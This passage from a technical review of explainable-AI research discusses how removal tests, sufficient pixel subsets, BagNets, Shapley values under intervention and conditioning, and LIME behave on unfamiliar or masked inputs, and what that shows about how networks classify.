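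The ImageNet results suggest the same. For new Inception v3 networks, selected pixels gave a top-1 accuracy 6.8 points higher than random pixels did, but random pixels gave a higher top-5 accuracy (85.4% against 83.7%). One would expect this if the selected pixels mainly convey a single answer, since they are little help when that answer is wrong. With ResNet50, selected pixels were ahead on both measures, but their lead was 10.0 points in top-1 accuracy and only 1.4 in top-5.

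Among several other checks, Carter and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the average subset for ResNet18 only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. They did not report training a network on the masks alone, the test Rong and colleagues used to show that masks from other explanation methods can reveal the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines explanation methods that learn to encode predictions in the features they select. It proposes judging those features with a separate model that approximates the true relation between the label and any subset of the input. Carter and colleagues could have used the networks trained on random pixels for roughly this purpose, but they did not report how those networks performed on the selected pixels.

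The locations of the pixels are also less informative than they seem. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 images, but moved towards the centre once a tiny amount of random noise broke ties in the search. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version of the search gave subsets near the edges even for ResNet18, whose subsets from the slower search were distributed differently. Subsets also clustered near the borders on ImageNet, where only the gradient version was practical. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the search method may partly explain the clustering.

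### Sufficient subsets for the wrong label

Other researchers have used the same search to find subsets for labels unrelated to the photograph. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) paired four random ImageNet photographs with each of five random labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel". For all 20 pairs, the gradient search found a subset of pixels on which a vision transformer gave the random label more than 90% confidence. The paper compares the search to an adversarial attack and concludes that a sufficient subset may not show what the network used for its original decision.

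Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because the visible pixels are unmodified. However, the search chooses each replacement to keep confidence high. Hase and colleagues' text experiments showed how such a search can exploit erratic responses to fragments. The CIFAR-10 subsets also transferred poorly between networks without retraining. ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with a different random seed reached only 25.8% on them. That is above the 10% expected from guessing, so the subsets contain some shared signal, but most of their effect is specific to one set of weights.

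The paper tests only twenty combinations on a transformer and does not repeat the test on convolutional networks. It also leaves open whether pixel subsets chosen to support random labels would generalise. A researcher could assign every image a random label, search for pixels that support it, and train a new network to predict the labels from those pixels. If the network succeeded on held-out images, this would show that pixel selection alone can produce the accuracy that Carter and colleagues attribute to the data.

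The researchers found that the pixel subsets grew when they trained and tested networks with a random 20% of the pixels set to zero. These networks were also more accurate on damaged images, with ResNet20's accuracy rising from 69.4% to 75.5%. The training may have made the networks rely on more of each image, as the researchers suggest, or it may have accustomed them to masked images, leaving fewer erratic responses for the search to exploit.

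### BagNets

A different kind of network provides evidence without masking. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built the BagNets to use only local evidence. Hesse and colleagues later tested one of these networks. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each final feature depends on one small patch of the image. A linear classifier scores each patch for every class, and the average of these scores does not depend on how the patches are arranged.

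A BagNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as good as AlexNet. A BagNet using 33-by-33 patches, each about 2% of the image, scored 87.6%, and the ordinary ResNet50 that Carter and colleagues tested scored 92.9%. Because BagNets classify intact photographs, neither filled-in pixels nor a biased choice of pixels can explain their accuracy, so local signal is enough for much of ImageNet.

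This supports only part of the case for overinterpretation. A BagNet adds up evidence from patches all over the photograph, so its accuracy does not show that a tenth of the pixels would be enough. Many of its cues also make sense to people. It recognises a tench, a fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold the fish for the camera.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They masked separate patches one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects on the class score add up if the patches are far enough apart. For example, if masking two patches separately lowers the score by 2 and by 1, masking both lowers it by 3. VGG-16 came close to this when the patches' width and spacing both exceeded about 30 pixels, but deeper networks such as ResNet-50 departed from it more. So BagNets are a fair guide to how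 VGG-16 combines evidence and a weaker one for later networks. The comparison also relies on masked images, although every network was tested with the same masks.

### Sufficient regions in newer networks

A search over larger patches is less able to exploit individual pixels. Partly for this reason, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided photographs into 49 patches and blurred the hidden ones. They looked for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. The sets they found averaged 7.3 patches, or 15% of the image, for ResNet50, 6.1 for ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and 8.0 for the transformer Swin-T. Networks can therefore stay confident on a small part of an image even when the search doesn't select individual pixels. But patches of this size can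 show a recognisable part of an object, such as a beak, so these results aren't evidence of overinterpretation.

The search also found several different sufficient sets per photograph, about seven for ResNet50 and ten for ConvNeXt-T. If any one of several sets is sufficient, finding one does not show which the network relied on when all were visible.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 models, including several of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. They restored pixels to a blank image, most influential first, until the model gave the original label again, with any level of confidence. EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average. The three ConvNeXt-V2 models needed 5.0% to 8.1%, three versions of ResNet152 about 14%, and Inception v3 23.9%.

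Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, but they also point out that a network has to handle masked images well to recognise anything in so few pixels. A small set could therefore mean that a network is robust. The gradient search found sets covering only 9.1% of the image for Inception v3, even though its sets had to keep 90% confidence and Kelly and colleagues set no minimum. The two studies used different photographs and possibly different weights, but a gap this large suggests that the size of a set depends heavily on how researchers search for it.

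The studies also differ on whether misclassified images have smaller subsets. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors in practice. Kelly and colleagues found larger subsets for misclassified ImageNet photographs, by 2.6 percentage points of the image area. One study fixed the confidence and the other fixed only the label, so they did not measure quite the same thing, and it would be premature to treat subset size as a warning that a prediction is wrong.

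## Whether behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is evidence of reasoning

When a network stays confident after being shown only a few scattered pixels, Carter and colleagues consider this a fault in the network, while critics of removal tests tend to blame the test. The two sides can agree on what the network did but disagree about whether its output on an image that would never occur in practice is evidence of how it classifies ordinary images.

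### One fall in confidence, two possible causes

Hooker and colleagues designed their retraining test to address an identification problem, meaning that the available data can't determine the quantity of interest. A removal test measures only the total fall in confidence. A fall of 65 points could be 60 points from lost evidence and 5 from the image being unfamiliar, or the reverse. Masking more photographs in the same way doesn't help, because each new measurement also combines the two effects.

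Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained network, replacing some features clearly caused the output to change. Asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a network with different training data. On this view, there is no correct way to split the 65 points for the network under test.

Replacing a feature removes the original content and puts something else in its place. Researchers can vary the replacement while keeping the weights and the hidden patches the same. When they did this with ResNet-50, the network was far more accurate with layer masking than with black squares. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a particular fill, even for a single network. However, there may be no perfectly neutral fill that would let researchers measure the effect of the lost evidence alone.

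### Social misalignment

Hase and colleagues think the real problem is what people take an explanation to mean. They borrow a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation socially misaligned when it conveys a different kind of information than people expect. For example, a system might pick out supporting words after reaching a decision, while its users assume that the decision came from those words.

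Hase and colleagues suggest that people who read that a feature was important expect to learn how the model came to treat it as evidence during training. They don't expect the explanation to depend on the random seed or the designer's choice of settings. On unfamiliar inputs it can depend on both, because the training data didn't constrain the model's output for those inputs.

Their example is a language model, BERT, trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder, the MASK token. Each example has only one word, so the model always receives the same input, a single MASK token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data.

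Importance scores can differ for reasons unrelated to anything the model learned about words. Suppose that two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "wonderful" a 95% chance of being positive, but the first gives the placeholder a 50% chance and the second gives it 90%. The importance of "wonderful" is then 45 points in the first copy and 5 in the second, although the copies may agree on every word in the dictionary. In the second copy, a negative word that the model classifies with 95% confidence would get an importance of 85 points, because the placeholder has only a 10% chance of being negative.

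Hase and colleagues don't test their claim about what people expect from an explanation, and they acknowledge in a footnote that different groups may read explanations differently. An engineer debugging a particular network, for example, may want to know about quirks that came from its random seed. The argument also fits some of the image results poorly. Several other convolutional networks shared ResNet-50's bias on photographs with black squares, so the random seed is unlikely to be the main cause. The networks more likely learned to associate black squares with crosswords from real examples. An explanation based on black squares would still mislead readers, but because of something the network had learned.

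Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, accept both the identification argument and the misalignment argument, but they leave the model unchanged and make the altered text natural. They use a second language model to rewrite the words that an explanation ranks highest, to try to change the first model's answer. They rate an explanation more highly when fewer words have to be rewritten to change the answer.

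To check whether the rewritten text was familiar to the tested model, the researchers counted the altered film reviews that the model rated as less probable than 99% of the originals. For an off-the-shelf version of Gemma-2b, 93% to 99% of reviews with placeholders fell below this threshold, compared with 1% to 11% of rewritten ones. For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, hardly any altered reviews did, whichever method had produced them. Whether an alteration makes text unfamiliar can therefore depend on the model.

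Rewriting can also add evidence as well as remove it. The second model is given the target answer, so it can replace "dull" with "brilliant". If the prediction flips, this shows that words in that position can support the opposite answer, but not that the original word supported the original answer.

### Shapley values and the features left out

The choice between artificial and realistic inputs is easiest to work through with Shapley values, which SHAP uses to divide a prediction among the features. For any set of features *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is the amount that *i* adds to *v*, averaged over every order in which the features could become known:

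*φ*ᵢ = Σ (|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*))

Here *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and the sum runs over all sets *S* of features that don't include *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The values for all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

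The formula does not specify how to fill in the features outside *S*. Under the intervention rule, a researcher fills them with values from the data without regard to the known features, which can create combinations that never occur. Under the conditioning rule, the researcher uses only values that occur together with those of the known features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the rules on a very small example. Feature *x*₁ is a fair coin that comes up 0 or 1, feature *x*₂ always copies it, and the model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. For the input *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the average outputs are:

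| Known features | Intervention | Conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. Under intervention, *x*₁ is still a coin toss, so the average output is 0.5. Under conditioning, *x*₁ must equal its copy, so the output is 1. With two features there are two orders, and the Shapley values are:

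- Intervention, *x*₁: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
- Intervention, *x*₂: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0
- Conditioning, *x*₁: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25
- Conditioning, *x*₂: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

Conditioning gives half the credit to a feature that the model does not use. Intervention avoids this, but it requires running the model on inputs that never occur, such as *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1.

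Removal tests on images involve the same choice. Filling the removed region with grey intervenes by setting its pixels to one fixed value, while filling it with a generator's output attempts to condition on the rest of the image. Picard and colleagues' husky classifier is a version of the copied coin example, because the generator replaces missing snow with more snow.

### The case for intervening

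Janzing and colleagues defend intervention with a causal argument. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers entered into a model. A person's age and income may influence each other or share a cause, but the entered numbers are what cause the model's output, and changing the entered age doesn't change the person's real age. To find out what one number does, a researcher should therefore set it and leave the others as they usually are, without adjusting them to match. This intervention rule requires no knowledge of how age and income are related in the world.

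The theory behind SHAP required conditioning, but the software used intervention as an easier approximation. Other researchers had begun to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that intervention was correct and that these changes made the explanations worse.

They supported this with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. They took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from its average. Shapley values under intervention came closer to this than those under conditioning. But for a linear model the intervention rule produces exactly this quantity, apart from estimation error, so a supporter of conditioning would not accept it as the right answer. The copied coin is the better argument, because an explanation that credits something the model doesn't use is hard to call correct.

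### The case for realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that intervention has a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, because it averages over outputs that training did not constrain. The data manifold is the set of inputs that can really occur.

They also point out that many different formulas give identical outputs on all real data. The copied coin shows how much this matters. Besides the model that outputs *x*₁, imagine one that outputs *x*₂ and one that outputs the product *x*₁*x*₂. All three are right on every input that occurs, so no amount of training data could favour one of them. Their Shapley values at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 are:

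| Model | Intervention (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Conditioning (*x*₁, *x*₂) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| *x*₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Unlike conditioning, intervention distinguishes the three models. If training could have produced any of the three, the random seed may have determined which one it produced, so the intervention values describe something the network did not learn from the data. Supporters of intervention can answer that the values still accurately describe the trained network. A model can also behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, which weakens any audit that relies on artificial inputs.

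Frye and colleagues created a case with a known answer by generating 10,000 points with 20 numbers each. In a normal point, all 20 numbers were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five numbers were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found every outlier. The researchers reasoned that a correct explanation should give the five highest scores to those five numbers. Under intervention, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test with very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Under conditioning, far fewer failed.

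They attribute the errors to uncontrolled behaviour on unrealistic inputs, but the detector may have behaved sensibly. Mixing numbers from different points produces jumbles of 0s and 1s that are unlike normal points, and the detector often labelled them as outliers. On this reading, intervention failed because its comparison points were poor examples of normal data. The answer key also gives the reason a point is an outlier in the data, but a detector can get every answer right without giving all five numbers equal weight, as with the synthetic images described earlier.

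In another experiment, they trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and computed its Shapley values under both rules. They then trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of drugs and worked out how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the original model's conditioning values. Frye and colleagues explain this agreement by showing that, as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditioning values come to depend only on how informative each feature is about the label. That information is useful, but it is mainly about the data. Retraining tests such as ROAR have the same limitation for much the same reason.

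### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of rule depends on the purpose of the explanation, because intervention is true to the model and conditioning is true to the data.

Researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Under conditioning, body mass index received credit even though the model had no access to it, because it is correlated with features the model used. Someone who wants to know what the model computes would call this a mistake, but it could help someone checking whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its designers left out.

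Chen and colleagues used loan applicants as their example for explaining the model. They set each applicant's features to the average, in the order of their Shapley values, and recorded the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when the order came from interventional Shapley values. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because in their linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the score by exactly that feature's interventional value. The example still supports their point, since the bank's decision depends only on its own model.

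To test explanations of the data, the researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They first fitted a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditioning spread the credit over the whole group and so found more of the 40 genes. When they switched to a model that spreads weight across correlated genes, intervention also reflected the correlations better. A researcher interested in the biology can therefore change the model instead of switching from intervention to conditioning.

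Chen and colleagues think it is better to be true to the model for most uses of explanation methods. According to Sarpong and Commey, intervention measures how forcing a feature to its reference value would change the prediction, while conditioning measures how observing the feature changes the expected prediction.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes it as a well-known tension and takes an extreme position. Its method estimates importance from data and predictions without running the model on any new input, so its explanations can only be true to the data. *FADO* (2026) warns against reading too much into the causal argument for intervention, which concerns the predictor's inputs and not the process that produced the data. For example, a large intervention value for blood pressure doesn't mean that lowering a patient's blood pressure would prolong their life.

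In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions of Shapley values and gave the highest rating for clarity to the one that draws every missing feature independently. That version also creates the most artificial inputs. The rating shows which explanations people find easy to read, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

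### How well artificial inputs predict ordinary behaviour

Most of this debate is about principles, but researchers can measure part of it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, used LIME to explain 250 predictions about people's incomes. For each prediction, LIME fits a simple model to artificial records. Burger checked how well this simple model matched the original model on the 50 most similar real people.

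The mean squared error was 0.0172 with LIME's own artificial records and 0.0064 with records resampled from real people nearby. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's records as unusual, compared with 10% of real ones. Behaviour on the more unusual set of records was therefore a worse guide to behaviour on real ones, although Burger notes that LIME's records also differed in other ways, such as how widely they were spread.

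Even with realistic inputs, it was still unclear which features mattered. When Burger shuffled the features of the nearby records independently, the error barely changed, at 0.0066, but the top-ranked feature changed in 20% of cases. Just drawing a new sample of nearby records changed it in 8%. Two explanations can therefore predict a model's output about equally well but differ on which features were important.

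Making inputs realistic is also difficult. In a related test, Burger added random noise to five numerical features, and 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Using noise that preserved the correlations between features did not reduce this share. Burger concludes that an explanation of behaviour on plausible records should use plausible records, but that studying hypothetical inputs is legitimate if the study states that goal.

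Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue more generally that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it amounts to a definite claim, and a highlighted region alone does not. It could mean that the prediction depends on the region or that the region alone would be enough to produce it. The intended use has to determine the claim, which then determines which comparison inputs are appropriate.

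Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The Shapley values are accurate as shares of the total, but they don't help an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

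This account does not fully settle how to treat unfamiliar inputs. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish choosing what to measure from measuring it wrongly, and they say that the choice of replacement values can be either, depending on the setting. A black square could therefore be legitimate for one question and a measurement error for another.

### What the function computes, what it learned and what it uses

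Much of the disagreement recedes once a user says which of three things they want to know.

Some users want to know what function a network computes. For this purpose, its output on a photograph with black squares matters as much as its output on an intact one, because the function covers every possible image. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) accepts impossible inputs, such as teenage grandmothers, when the aim is only to recreate a model's decision boundary. It adds that users and regulators may care how a deployed model handles hypothetical cases outside the real data. If a faulty camera could produce black squares, a network that classifies the resulting photographs as crossword puzzles has a defect worth finding.

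Other users want to know what the network learned from its training data. Hase and colleagues' objection is strongest for these users, because the output on an unfamiliar input may depend more on the seed than on the data. Training several copies with different seeds would help to check this. A response that all the copies share probably comes from the data or the design, while one that varies between copies does not come from the data alone. In the copied-coin example, a network learns from the data to output the shared value, but the data do not determine whether it uses *x*₁, *x*₂ or both.

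Most people who read an attribution map probably want to know what drives the network's decisions in normal use, and neither rule alone can show this. Conditioning can credit a cue that the network ignores, while intervention can trigger responses that never occur in practice. Comparing real images that differ in the cue, such as X-rays with and without the metal token, avoids both problems when such images exist. If two cues never occur apart, as with the copied coin, every input that separates them is unfamiliar, so no one can distinguish the three coin models by their behaviour on real inputs.

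A researcher who cannot test a network's reasoning with familiar inputs has to either use an unfamiliar one, and assume the network processes it in its usual way, or look inside the network. Looking inside raises a similar problem. Researchers often test a theory about a network's inner workings by changing its internal signals and watching the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many of these methods often push the signals outside their natural range. The change can be harmless if later layers ignore it. The paper calls the change pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway and the output still confirms the researcher's theory. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to tell these cases apart, and notes that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.
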